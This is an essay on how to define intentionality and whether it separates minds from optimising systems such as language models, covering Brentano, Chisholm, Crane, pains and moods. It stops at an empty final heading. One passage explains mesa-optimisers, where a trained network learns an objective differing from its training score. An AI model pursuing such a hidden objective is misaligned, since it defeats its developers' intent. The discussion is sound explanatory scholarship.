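# Intentionality: how to define it, and whether it separates minds from optimising computational processes

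## What intentionality means and what has to be decided

Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. Beliefs, desires, fears and memories have it, and words, maps and photographs seem to have it too. The word owes its modern use to Franz Brentano, who held in 1874 that all mental phenomena have this property and that nothing physical does. People now use this idea to argue that an AI system has no mind, because it only optimises a score or only predicts the next word, and so nothing inside it is really about anything. To judge this argument, we first have to define "about" and "optimises", because neither word has a fixed meaning in everyday speech.

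### Aboutness

The belief that it is raining is about today's weather, and the desire for a mosquito to go away is directed at the mosquito and at the possibility of its leaving. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* starts from cases like these and offers "aboutness" as a one-word definition. A road sign with an arrow and a town's name on it is about that town, but only because people made it and read it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, and contrast it with the original intentionality that a belief seems to have without anyone interpreting it.

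"Aboutness" is too narrow a definition of intentionality, which covers whatever is about something or purports to be. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, illustrates this with two names. "Zeus" is about nobody, since Zeus doesn't exist, but it purports to be about someone. It would therefore be misleading to count "Saul Kripke", which is about a real philosopher, as a case of intentionality and leave out "Zeus".

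### Intending, and intensionality with an s

The word "intentionality" comes from the Latin verb *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind aiming at its objects to an archer aiming arrows at targets. Intending to do something is much narrower, because an intention is only one type of mental state, with a special role in bringing about actions. The intention to finish an article by Friday has intentionality because it is about a future action, just as the belief that today is Tuesday has intentionality because it is about today. Translations of Edmund Husserl and other phenomenologists blur this distinction by saying that an experience "intends" a tree when they mean only that it is an experience of a tree. Showing that a machine never intends to do anything would therefore leave open whether any of its states is about anything.

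Intensionality, with an s, is a feature of sentences. A place in a sentence is intensional if replacing the word or phrase there with another that stands for the same thing can turn a true sentence into a false one. In Speaks's example, John believes that the world's most famous sheep is famous. That sheep is Dolly, the cloned one, but if John has never heard of her, "John believes that Dolly the sheep is famous" is false.

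Sentences about beliefs often behave like this, which is one reason people mix up the two words. But a sentence can have either feature without the other. "The thick blue line on my map represents the St. Joseph River" reports aboutness, yet it seems to stay true whichever name we use for the river. "Mammals have a greater chance of heart failure than flatworms because they have hearts" doesn't attribute aboutness to anything. Yet replacing "hearts" with "kidneys" makes the explanation false, even if we suppose, as philosophers do for the sake of the example, that exactly the same creatures have hearts as have kidneys.

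### Content, vehicle and attitude

The content of a state is what it presents, for example that it is raining. Content is more than the thing referred to. "Dolly has a heart" and "Dolly has a kidney" concern the same sheep and, on the supposition just made, the same class of animals, but a listener learns different things from them. Speaks reports a widely held view that content also determines what is referred to, if anything is. On this view, "Zeus" has a content that picks out nobody, which would explain how a name can seem to be about someone when it isn't.

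The vehicle is the physical state or pattern that carries the content. We can't infer the properties of the content from those of the vehicle. Ink on paper and a pattern of sound can both carry the content that it is raining, though neither is wet. In a 1992 passage reproduced in the blog post *First mention of ‘content/vehicle’ distinction?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne point out that a picture of something microscopic can be enormous, and that an oil painting can show an artist sketching in charcoal.

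An adding machine shows how vehicles and contents fit together. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* describes such a machine using a mapping from types of physical state to numbers. Putting the machine into the state paired with 2 and then the state paired with 3 causes it to go into the state paired with 5. If the same pattern holds for all the pairs of numbers in question, the machine computes addition. The physical states are the vehicles and the numbers are their contents. Egan also notes that a mapping alone is a weak basis for content, because with enough ingenuity a person can pair the states of almost anything with numbers. Most theorists therefore look for a stronger relation between a vehicle and what it represents, such as a causal link or a biological function.

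The same distinction clears up a confusion about the word "feature" in research on the inner mechanisms of neural networks. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word sometimes refers to a component inside the network, such as a direction in its activation space, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. In the first sense a feature is a vehicle, and in the second it is a content. Asking which patterns of activity do the representing is a different research project from asking whether they represent bridges or only the statistics of the word "bridge". Arguments about machine minds usually depend on the second question.

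Many mental states are attitudes towards contents that a that-clause can express, and philosophers call these propositional attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief divides them into a subject, an attitude and a proposition, as when Ahmed (the subject) hopes (the attitude) that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life (the proposition). Someone else may fear or doubt the same proposition. Not every intentional state fits this pattern, since loving a person is directed at the person and not at a proposition.

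The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* divides the attitudes into two broad camps, cognitive (believing, suspecting, expecting) and conative (desiring, wishing, hoping). They differ in their direction of fit. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the man's basket holds margarine, the detective should correct his record, whereas the shopper should change what is in the basket. Hubbs (2016), in *Anscombe on Intentions and Commands*, traces the contrast to a remark by Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus, which Anscombe uses several times, that the mistake in a case like the shopper's is one of performance, not of judgment. John Searle later applied the idea to mental states in general. Beliefs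 and perceptions, like the detective's record, ought to match the world, while desires and intentions, like the shopping list, are satisfied only if the world changes to match them.

Direction of fit matters for machines because the objection that a system only predicts is different from the objection that it only pursues a goal. If a predicting system has contentful states at all, we would expect it to have states like the detective's list. Pursuing a goal in the full sense seems to require states like the shopper's list as well.

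### What "optimising" refers to

An optimising process changes something so as to raise or lower a score. People also call a system "optimising" if its behaviour has that effect. The word's meanings are easy to confuse, because it can apply to a process that selects or trains, to the system that process produces, or to a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal.

In natural selection, organisms with some heritable traits leave more descendants than others, so those traits spread without anyone selecting them. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, calculates whether slightly increasing each adjustable number in the network would raise or lower the error. It then moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats.

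A product of optimisation need not do any optimising itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself runs no search. The same is generally true of a network that sorts images. Training reduced its error, but the finished network just turns pictures into labels. A good result also doesn't prove that any optimising took place. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe.

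Hubinger and colleagues use "optimiser" only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well by an objective represented inside it. A planning program does this, as does TreeQN, a learning agent that searches a tree of possible future states to rate its actions. A trained network could learn to do this without its programmers building in the search, which would make it what the paper calls a mesa-optimiser. Its objective may differ from the score used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would do equally well in training. Their behaviour would differ only in a maze with blue doors and red objects.

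Some definitions of optimisation don't require internal search. One by Alex Flint, which Kenton and colleagues list among several rivals, counts any part of the world as an optimising system if it reliably ends up in one of a few target states. A room with a working thermostat and heater plausibly qualifies, since it keeps returning to the set temperature, although nothing in it searches through plans. Anyone who argues from the premise that a system "only optimises" therefore has to say which definition they are using.

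To a first approximation, natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Most of its products, such as plants, only carry out routines that selection has left them with, but human beings plan, often for ends that do not increase their number of descendants. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. It still supports a modest point. Human minds came from a process that, as far as anyone can tell, had no states that were about anything, so having such an origin cannot by itself rule out having such states.

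### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution over text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages in making one into a chatbot. In pretraining, the network receives text from a collection that often runs to trillions of words, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point it computes the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", a well-trained network might give the highest probability to "be". A loss function measures how far off the prediction was, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train the base model on prompts paired with suitable responses,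 and then on responses that people have ranked, to make it favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The objective that shaped a language model does not fully describe what the model does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the conclusion that a language model is only a next-token predictor, which also ignores post-training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial, adds that training any flexible model by gradient descent, including on next-word prediction, can produce a network that does some optimising of its own, for instance by planning. These are reasons to examine the trained network, but they do not establish that anything in it has content. A chess program also plans, and its search does not obviously establish that anything in the program has content.

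### The questions and the test cases

Someone who wants to judge the argument against machine minds has three things to decide.

1. What is intentionality? If a dependable correlation with something else is enough, a fuel gauge has it. Demand that a state be able to get things wrong, or that it be conscious, and the list of things that qualify shrinks.
2. Does a given system have it in its own right? Sentences on a screen may be about the weather just as a road sign is about a town, by courtesy of the people who write and read them.
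3. Does having it mark off minds? The answer could be no for either of two reasons: some things without minds might have intentionality, or some mental states, such as an itch, might lack it.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, someone could accept that a language model has states of its own that are about the world and still deny that it has a mind.

Five cases put pressure on any proposed answer:

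- A compass needle carries information about where the North Pole is, and none about polar bears, though polar bears live there.
- A thermostat turns on a heater when the room gets cold, and would go on doing so if somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room.
- A frog's fly detector is a state of its nervous system that flies set off, and that a bee sometimes sets off too.
- A mouse seeking cheese, in an example from Kenton and colleagues, heads for the square where the cheese usually is, and changes its choice once it has learned that the cheese usually lies on the other side.
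- A language model, trained largely on text, produces fluent sentences about rain, butter and Zeus.

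## Defining intentionality: Brentano's account and later tests

To decide whether a frog's fly detector or a language model has intentionality, we need a more exact definition than "aboutness". Most modern attempts go back to two paragraphs in Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano wanted to establish psychology as a science, so he needed a criterion to separate its subject matter from that of physics. He took one from medieval philosophy, the "intentional (or mental) inexistence of an object". A person who judges must affirm or deny something, and a person who loves must love something. Brentano thought no physical phenomenon shows anything like this.

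### Three theses in one passage

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds three theses in the passage:

1. States such as believing, loving and hoping are directed at things other than themselves.
2. The objects at which they are directed have the feature that Brentano calls intentional inexistence.
3. All mental phenomena have intentionality, and nothing else does.

The first two claims are hard to separate. If loving or believing always requires something that is loved or believed, then every intentional state has an "intentional object", and we need to know what sort of thing that object is. The third claim could be false even if the first two are true.

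The third thesis is also easy to misread, because by "physical phenomena" Brentano meant colours, sounds, warmth and the like, as they appear to us. He was distinguishing between kinds of appearance. Hearing has an object, the sound, but the sound itself has no object. Crane, in *Brentano’s concept of intentional inexistence*, points out that Brentano was not concerned with physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Analytic philosophers later turned the thesis into a claim about mental and physical things in the world, as Crane's encyclopedia entry on intentionality does openly. People who use the thesis against AI systems need this later version, because Brentano's own claim about physical phenomena does not cover brains or computers.

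Even the first thesis needs a qualification, because Brentano held that every mental act is also directed, in a secondary way, at itself. A person who hears a tone, for example, is also aware of hearing it. It is also unclear how many features Brentano was describing. Besides inexistence, he mentions "reference to a content" and "direction toward an object", and Crane takes all these phrases to describe the same feature. Tănăsescu, in *The Intentionality of Sensation and the Problem of Classification of Philosophical Sciences*, counts three features and argues that direction toward an object does not apply to sensations. If Tănăsescu is right, Brentano's description does not fit all the phenomena he meant it to cover.

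### What "inexistence" means

Readers have taken Brentano's term "inexistence" in two ways. On one reading, it means that a mind can be directed at something that doesn't exist. Chisholm's example in *Perceiving* (1957) is that Diogenes could have looked for an honest man even if there had been no honest men, but he couldn't have sat in his tub if there had been no tub. On the other reading, the object exists *in* the mental act, as a heard sound exists in the hearing of it.

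Crane makes a good case that the 1874 text has the second meaning. When Brentano introduces the term, he draws no contrast between objects that exist and objects that don't. He believed that science studies only appearances, which are signs of an underlying reality that we can't know as it is in itself. On that view Paris is as much an appearance as Pegasus, so Pegasus poses no special problem. Brentano was also following Aristotle, who thought that when the eye sees something blue, it takes on the blueness without the matter.

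The first reading fits what Brentano wrote later. In 1911 he reissued part of the book with an appendix, in which he held that the mind is always directed at things and that these things need not exist. For one house to be larger than another, both houses must exist, but for someone to think of a centaur, only the thinker must exist. Brentano therefore doubted whether thinking of something is a relation and suggested calling it "quasi-relational". The English edition prints the 1874 text with the later remarks, and its editor plays down the difference in the notes, which helps explain why so many readers have confused the two views.

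The later idea is more useful as a test, because we can at least ask whether a frog's nervous system could be in a given state when there is no fly. It is hard to say what it would mean for a fly to exist "in" that state.

### Thinking of what does not exist

Brentano's later view leads to a puzzle. Each of these claims looks true, but they cannot all be true:

1. Thinking of something is a relation between the thinker and the thing.
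2. A relation can hold only between things that exist.
3. People sometimes think of things that do not exist.

In the usual example, the explorer Ponce de León searched for the fountain of youth, which does not exist. If searching were a relation, and relations required two existing things, the fountain would have to exist.

On Brentano's 1874 view, the object of every thought is something in the mind. This avoids the puzzle by giving up the third claim. But Ponce de León wasn't searching for anything in his own mind, since he would not have needed to travel to find it.

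Brentano's student Alexius Meinong gave up the second claim. He thought that for any group of properties there is an object that has them, and that some of these objects do not exist. On his view, the fountain of youth is a fountain and its waters give everlasting life, but it does not exist. Bertrand Russell found this intolerable because it also commits us to golden mountains and round squares.

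Terence Parsons and Edward Zalta have tried to keep the advantages of Meinong's view in more recent theories. Parsons distinguishes ordinary properties that help to settle which object something is, such as being a fountain, from properties that don't, such as existing. He also uses "there is" in a sense that doesn't imply existence, so that "there are things that do not exist", or ∃x(¬E!x) in symbols, is not a contradiction. Zalta, building on the work of Meinong's student Ernst Mally, treats the fountain as an abstract object. It exists, but it only "encodes" the property of being a fountain, and nothing actually has all the properties it encodes.

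These theories make sense of some inferences that look valid, such as the inference from "The ancient Greeks worshipped Zeus" to "There was something the ancient Greeks worshipped". Most analytic philosophers still reject the theories because they seem to require too many strange objects and fit badly with a scientific picture of the world.

Russell's own solution was to deny that such thoughts are about the things they seem to be about. He took "Pegasus" to be short for a description such as "the winged horse". To believe that Pegasus doesn't exist is then to believe that it is not the case that exactly one thing is a winged horse:

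¬∃x(Fx ∧ ∀y(Fy → y = x)), where F stands for "is a winged horse".

This belief is true, and no winged horse has to exist for anyone to hold it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same treatment makes "The Greeks worshipped Zeus" false, and that sentence seems plainly true.

Another of Brentano's students, Kasimir Twardowski, prepared the way for rejecting the first claim by separating the content of a mental act from its object. *Brentano, Franz Clemens (1838–1917)* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) gives the example of seeing Jones, where Jones is the object and a visual image is the content. Edmund Husserl then argued that the object of a thought is never part of the act of thinking. If the object doesn't exist, the thinker isn't related to anything, and there is only an act with a certain content. Husserl later used the word "noema" for the internal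 structure that makes an act directed as it is. To study this structure, he proposed setting aside the question of whether the object is real. On this account, directedness belongs to the act itself, whether or not its object exists.

Brentano's last view also denies that thinking is a relation. When we think of Mary rejecting unicorns, he held, we think directly of Mary and only indirectly of what she rejects, so we don't need unicorns in addition to Mary. Crane objects that calling thought "quasi-relational" mostly restates the problem. Husserl's version is more substantial, but it makes ordinary thoughts about things that exist harder to understand. Suppose Ava believes that Lionel Jospin, the former French prime minister, is a Socialist. Her belief is a state inside her, yet it seems essential to the belief that it is about one particular man, whom she may never have met. If thinking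 of him isn't a relation to him, we need another explanation of why her belief is about him rather than somebody just like him.

We can define intentionality without choosing between these solutions. Each tries to account for the fact that Ponce de León could search for a fountain that didn't exist. That fact rules out the simple theory that a state is about whatever is causing it at the time. As Brentano noted in 1911, a cause and its effect must both exist.

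### Chisholm's tests for sentences

Arguments about non-existent objects tend to go unresolved, because the two sides disagree about what there is. The American philosopher W. V. Quine recommended "semantic ascent", which means talking about words instead, since both sides agree that there are words. Chisholm applied this to intentionality by looking for features that distinguish the sentences we use to report intentional states from other sentences. He proposed three, and a simple sentence counts as intentional if it has any one of them.

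A sentence passes the first test, which concerns existence, if it contains a name or description and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the name or description applies to something, or that it applies to nothing. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes, because honest men may or may not exist, whether or not he looked for one. "Diogenes sits in his tub" fails, because it implies that there is a tub.

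The second test is for sentences that contain a clause. The sentence and its denial must both leave open whether the clause is true. "James believes there are tigers in India" passes. "He succeeded in visiting India" fails because it implies that he visited India. "He is able to visit India" doesn't imply that he visits India, but it fails too, because its denial implies that he doesn't.

The third test is the substitution test, described earlier as intensionality. In Chisholm's example, most people knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was the one in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman as president, but people did not know then that the man who would succeed Truman was the one in command.

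Philosophers more often use the names Hesperus and Phosphorus, old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. Suppose Ava sees Hesperus and believes that it is shining. She has heard of Phosphorus but thinks it is a different planet, which she can't see now. Then "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" is true and "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" is false, although the two names stand for the same thing. By contrast, if Jacques Chirac kicked Jospin when Jospin was prime minister, he kicked the prime minister, whatever Chirac believed about him.

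The German logician Gottlob Frege explained the difference in 1892. Each name presents the planet in its own way, which he called the name's sense. What Ava believes depends on this sense as well as the planet. This also explains why she can learn something from "Hesperus is Phosphorus" but not from "Hesperus is Hesperus".

Chisholm then restated Brentano's thesis as a claim about language. We never need intentional sentences to describe things that aren't psychological, with a possible exception for comparisons such as "Some lizards look like dragons". To describe believing, wanting or perceiving, we need either intentional sentences or special terms that we don't need for anything else.

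He knew that people use intentional sentences about machines, and gave the example "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12." But we can instead say that if someone presses the keys marked 7 and 5, the register will produce a slip marked 12, and nothing seems to be lost. He thought no such replacement works for sentences about people, and he tried several to see what would go wrong.

Suppose we say that the German word "Hund" applies, for a speaker called Karl, to whatever makes him answer "yes" when asked "Hund?". If Karl mistakes a fox for a dog, he'll say yes to the fox, so by this definition his word applies to foxes. We can repair the definition by saying that the word applies to whatever has the features Karl must *believe* a thing to have before he says yes, but "believe" is the kind of word we were trying to explain.

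Expectation seems more promising. We might say that Jones expects to meet his aunt at the station if he is in a bodily state that meeting her would satisfy, or that not meeting her would upset. But if he met her and took her for someone else, the meeting wouldn't satisfy the state. He might also meet her at the railway station while believing that it is the bus terminal, and be surprised. Each change to the definition that would handle these cases mentions what Jones believes or perceives.

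These failures support Chisholm's thesis but don't prove it. He tried a handful of definitions and allowed that someone might find a better one, and that the simple expectations of infants and animals might be definable in this way. His cash register example suggests a practical test for machines. If a plain description of keys and slips conveys everything that "knows" conveyed, the word was only a convenience. For a more complicated machine, we would have to produce the plain description before drawing that conclusion.

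### Why the tests fail

Some sentences about necessity pass the substitution test although they have nothing to do with minds. It is necessary that eight is greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets in the solar system, but it isn't necessary that the number of planets is greater than seven, because there might have been fewer. Sentences about laws of nature behave similarly. It may be a law that all Ps are Q, and everything that is Q may happen to be R, without it being a law that all Ps are R.

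Chisholm might reply that we can rephrase such sentences. He rephrases "This weapon, suitably placed, is capable of causing the destruction of Boston" as "If this weapon were suitably placed, then Boston would be destroyed". But the paraphrase is still about what would happen in circumstances that may never arise, and it is far from obvious that science could do without talk of laws and possibilities.

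Other sentences report something mental but still fail. "She sees the cat" fails the first test because it implies that there is a cat, and the second test doesn't apply because the sentence has no clause inside it. It also fails the third, the substitution test, because if the cat is the animal that broke the vase, then she sees the animal that broke the vase, even if she doesn't know that it did. "She sees that the cat is asleep" and reports of knowledge pass only the substitution test.

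One response is to say that merely seeing a thing is not an intentional state, though most philosophers count perception among the clearest cases of intentionality. Chisholm's restated thesis could avoid the problem, because "sees" may be one of the special terms we need only for psychological matters. But to apply that clause we must already know which matters are psychological, and the tests were supposed to help us find that out.

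The tests also have technical problems. *Chisholm on Brentano's thesis* shows that some of Chisholm's definitions count a sentence as intentional but not its negation. *Chisholm on Intentionality* reviews his many attempts and concludes that none is adequate. A sentence's passing the tests is at most a reason to look more closely at what it reports.

### Quine's dilemma

Quine agreed with Chisholm that we cannot define "believes", "means" and similar words without using others of the same kind. In *Word and Object* (1960), he pointed out that we can respond in two ways. We can conclude that such words are indispensable and that we need an independent science of intentionality, which means giving up physicalism. Or we can keep physicalism and conclude that the words are baseless and such a science would have nothing to study. Quine chose the second for describing what reality is ultimately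 like, but was happy to keep using the words in daily life.

Neither choice gives us a way to tell people from machines. If talk of beliefs is baseless, it is baseless for people too. If aboutness is real but can't be expressed in physical vocabulary, then we couldn't determine from a complete physical description of a brain or a computer whether it has any.

The dilemma also depends on the premise that Quine and Chisholm share. According to Crane's encyclopedia entry, late twentieth-century analytic philosophers usually rejected that premise and looked for conditions, stated without intentional words, under which a state has the content it has. Many of these theories start from natural signs, such as smoke, which means fire.

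### Directedness and aspectual shape

Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, returns to intentional states themselves and finds two features that run through recent discussions. The first is directedness: an intentional state seems to be a relation to an object, but it can't always be one, because the object may not exist. The second is that the state presents its object in a certain way, which the philosopher John Searle calls its aspectual shape. For example, Ava's belief presents Venus as Hesperus. Similarly, someone with a pain in the ankle feels it as being in the ankle, not as being in an arrangement of tendons, bone and muscle, although that is what an ankle is.

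Crane's definition explains why Chisholm's tests often work. The object of a state may not exist, so reports of the state often don't imply that it does. The state also has an aspectual shape, so we can't always replace one name for its object with another when we report it. But Crane treats these facts about sentences as guides to intentionality, not as what it consists in. His definition also covers states such as loving a person, whose object is not a proposition.

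Anders Nes objected in 2008 that an object that may not exist and an aspectual shape are not enough for intentionality, because dispositions have both features too. *Why the Mark of the Dispositional is not the Mark of the Intentional* (Voltolini 2020) sets out the example of a magnetic ball, which can be disposed to attract a metal pretzel even if there are no metal pretzels. There are also no passions for shrimp-flavoured ice cream, so "metal pretzel" and "passion for shrimp-flavoured ice cream" apply to the same things, namely none. Yet the ball isn't disposed to attract such a passion, so its disposition seems to have both an absent object and an aspectual shape.

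Crane answered that Nes had really found a feature of sentences about dispositions, but he also added a third condition, that the state must represent something. Voltolini finds this condition unhelpful because "represents" may just mean "has intentionality", in which case the condition adds nothing. Or it may mean that thinkers stand in a relation to physical symbols in their brains, which is one theory of thought among others and shouldn't be part of the definition.

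His own answer is that the two original features are sufficient if we understand them correctly. When Sean Connery thinks of Nessie, he thinks of a particular thing, though it doesn't exist. But the ball isn't disposed to attract any particular pretzel. If we imagine two possible worlds with a metal pretzel in each, nothing determines whether they are the same pretzel.

This does separate Nessie from the pretzel, but it seems to exclude too much. Diogenes's search for an honest man is a standard example of intentionality, even though he wasn't looking for any particular man. Voltolini also defines an intentional object as what the subject takes the state to be about. To apply that definition to a frog or a machine, we would first have to know that it takes things to be one way or another, which is part of what we want to find out.

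### A working definition

A better way to deal with the ball is to ask whether it can make a mistake. If it never meets a metal pretzel, it hasn't got anything wrong. If Ava believes that Phosphorus isn't shining, she has. This suggests three marks that a state must show in order to count as having intentionality:

1. **A possibly absent object.** It can be directed at something that isn't there or doesn't exist.
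2. **Aspectual shape.** It presents its object in one way and not in another, even when both ways pick out the same thing.
3. **The capacity to misrepresent.** It can present things as they are not, while still having its content.

We should apply these marks to kinds of state rather than to individual states. The belief that two and two make four can't be false, and nobody can know something that isn't true, but people who have such beliefs also have false ones, formed in much the same way. A woman who sees a cat can't be seeing one that doesn't exist, but the same visual system could make her seem to see a cat where there is only a cushion.

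Aboutness differs from relations such as kissing or sitting in because its object need not exist. This feature also made intentionality puzzling to Brentano in 1911. Some philosophers would still object to requiring it. They hold that a thought about a particular person or thing contains that very person or thing, so nobody could have had the thought if its object had never existed. Applying the mark to kinds of state meets part of this objection, because these philosophers accept that people can think in more general ways about what doesn't exist. But as the pretzel shows, dispositions seem to have this mark as well.

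One argument for aspectual shape is that we need it to explain how Ava can be perfectly rational and still believe one thing of Hesperus and another of Phosphorus. But aspectual shape comes in degrees. Even a compass has a little of it, because it indicates the North Pole and not the home of the polar bears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a limit to what such instruments can distinguish. If it is a law that current flows only where there is a difference in voltage, a needle that indicates the current also indicates the voltage difference. A person who doesn't know the law, however, can believe that there is a current without believing anything about voltage. The definition doesn't specify how fine the distinctions have to be. Some philosophers would also deny that aspectual shape is part of content, because they think that a name contributes only its bearer to what we believe.

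The capacity to misrepresent excludes both the ball and natural signs. If there is no smoke without fire, smoke can't be wrong about fire. Voltolini himself mentions, as a further feature of states whose content the world can fit or fail to fit, that they can be false as well as true. This mark is open to his complaint about representation, because nothing can misrepresent without representing. Still, it gives us a difference to look for between a state being wrong and merely having an unusual cause. When a bee sets off the frog's fly detector, the detector is wrong if its content is "fly", but not if its content is "small dark moving thing", and we need a theory of content to decide which it is.

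Desires fit the third mark less well. The horse in Chisholm's example wants to be fed even though nobody will feed it, and it isn't mistaken about anything. For desires, we instead have to ask whether the state sets a condition that the world can fail to meet. We must make sure this test still excludes the ball, since we could just as easily say that the world has failed to provide the ball with a pretzel.

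None of the three marks refers to consciousness, life or what a thing is made of. Crane would probably think this a mistake, because he holds that the question of whether a creature has intentionality belongs with the question of what it is like to be that creature. But if we included consciousness in the definition, an unconscious machine would lack intentionality just because of how we used the word, and we would have learned nothing about the machine. The marks also do not specify where a thing's aboutness comes from. A newspaper's forecast of rain on Friday has all three, because the rain may never come, the forecast presents the day as Friday rather than as somebody's birthday, and the forecast can be wrong.

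## Checking whether all minds, and only minds, have intentionality

Brentano's third thesis, as analytic philosophers now read it, combines two claims. The first is that everything mental has intentionality, which makes intentionality necessary for being mental. The second is that nothing else has it, which makes it sufficient. With M for "is mental" and I for "has intentionality", the claims are:

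∀x(Mx → Ix) and ∀x(Ix → Mx).

The claim that everything mental has intentionality and the claim that only mental things have it could each be true without the other. If only the first is true, lacking intentionality proves that something isn't mental, but having it doesn't prove that something is. If only the second is true, having intentionality proves that something is mental, but lacking it proves nothing.

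### What an argument against machine minds requires

The usual argument against machine minds has two premises:

1. Anything with a mind has intentionality.
2. A system that only optimises or predicts has no intentionality.

It follows that such a system has no mind. This argument uses only the "all" half of Brentano's thesis, so we can't refute its first premise by finding a mindless thing that has intentionality. The opposite argument, that a language model must have a mind because its states are about things, relies on the "only" half.

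The first premise, that every mind has some intentional states, is also weaker than Brentano's claim that every mental state is intentional. An itch that wasn't about anything would refute Brentano but not the premise, because people who itch also have beliefs. To refute the premise, we would need a creature that felt itches or pains but had no states about anything. Such a creature isn't obviously impossible, so it still matters whether pains and itches have intentionality.

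The claim that only minds have intentionality affects the argument indirectly, through the second premise, that computers lack intentionality. If a pane of glass has intentionality just because it could break, then a computer has it too, and the premise is false. Critics of machine minds therefore need a definition strict enough to exclude computers but not so strict that it excludes some minds.

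Pointing out that computers are physical isn't enough to support the second premise. Crane distinguishes the claim that nothing physical has intentionality from the claim that nothing non-mental has it. If physicalism is true, minds are physical, so some physical things have intentionality, but it could still be true that only minds have it.

### Pains

Many philosophers think it is obviously false that all mental states have intentionality, and their favourite example is pain. Colin McGinn argues that we distinguish a visual experience from what it is an experience of, but make no such distinction for pains. It seems silly to ask what a pain in the ankle is about.

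Brentano answered that the pain is itself the object, and that being in pain is the mental state directed at it. One reason to separate the two is that a pain can apparently wake someone from a dreamless sleep, which would mean the pain existed before the person was aware of it. Crane replies that an unconscious brain event may have woken the person, and that the pain may have begun only then. Most philosophers also prefer not to posit such mental objects, partly because it is unclear what would make one the same as another.

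Later intentionalists (defenders of the "all" half) hold that in pain we are aware of our own bodies. Michael Tye says that a pain represents damage to part of the body. Crane, following D. M. Armstrong and Michael Martin, says that a pain presents part of the body as having a certain quality. His best evidence is that nobody can concentrate on an ache in the hand without concentrating on the hand. Crane's encyclopedia entry adds the example of two pains that feel exactly alike, except that one seems to be in the left hand and the other in the right. He takes this to be a difference in what they are directed at.

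Phantom limbs also suggest that pains have intentionality. A man who has lost a leg may feel a pain in the missing foot. It seems to him that his body extends further than it does, not that there is a pain in mid-air. So the object of a pain can be absent, and a pain can misrepresent. Crane doesn't deny that the pain is real, but he thinks it is felt in a place where it can't be, much as a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the wrong direction. Since he also thinks that pains have aspectual shape, pains seem to have all three marks of intentionality in the working definition.

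Voltolini accepts that pains have locations but denies that this gives them objects. Oderberg (2017), in *Finality revived*, suggests that any intentionality here belongs to a person's thoughts about what they feel, not to the sensation, which animals can have without such thoughts. Phantom limbs count against this suggestion. A man who knows that his foot is gone may still feel pain in it, so the error doesn't seem to be in his thoughts.

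Another objection is that intentionality leaves out part of what pain is. The naggingness of a toothache doesn't seem to be about anything, and Crane's encyclopedia entry accepts that a pain has essential properties of this sort. Ned Block and Christopher Peacocke hold more generally that the content of an experience can't explain what it is like to have it. Oreffo (2019), in *Mentality as Nonderivative Intentionality*, disagrees. When we look at a daffodil and reflect on the experience, we seem to find a single yellowness, rather than one in what the experience represents and another in how it feels. The "all" half requires only that every mental state have some intentionality, so we can assess it without settling this dispute.

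### Moods

John Searle gives nervousness, elation and undirected anxiety as examples of mental states without intentionality. People are sometimes anxious without being able to say what about. Crane replies that the anxiety may still have an object, since people aren't always the best authorities on their own minds. But he also rejects the view that the object is whatever caused the anxiety, because the two can differ. A childhood encounter with one dog may cause a fear of a different dog years later, and a drug may cause someone to hate a person who had nothing to do with the drug.

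Crane asks instead what makes directed and undirected anxiety both cases of anxiety. If it is a pattern of behaviour, such as an obsessive concern with trivial details, that behaviour is itself directed at things. If it is a feeling that isn't directed at anything, he argues that nothing about the feeling connects it with anxiety in particular. Contentment could then feel to someone the way anxiety feels to us, which Crane finds very hard to believe.

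Crane prefers Jean-Paul Sartre's view that emotions are ways of apprehending the world. To an anxious person, the world seems potentially disturbing. To a depressed person, it seems pointless and colourless, even if they can't say what they are depressed about.

This is a plausible description of depression, but the argument for it has a gap. Someone who believes in undirected moods could say that anxiety is unpleasant by nature, so contentment could never feel like that, and still deny that anxiety is directed at anything. Crane assumes that an undirected feeling could in principle accompany any state, which is easier to believe about the way red looks than about the way anxiety feels.

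Voltolini also finds it unclear how anyone could be depressed about a world that doesn't exist, or how depression could present the world so that the person fails to recognise it as the one they encounter in other states, as Ava fails to recognise Venus. Crane later answers that moods are complex states, which we can reduce to simpler states that do have intentionality. Oreffo argues that moods differ from emotions only in what they are directed at.

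It is also unclear whether moods can misrepresent. A depressed man to whom everything seems pointless is wrong only if there is a fact about whether things have a point, and Crane leaves open whether the world can have such properties. Pains fit the working definition better than moods do.

### Sentences, pictures and compasses

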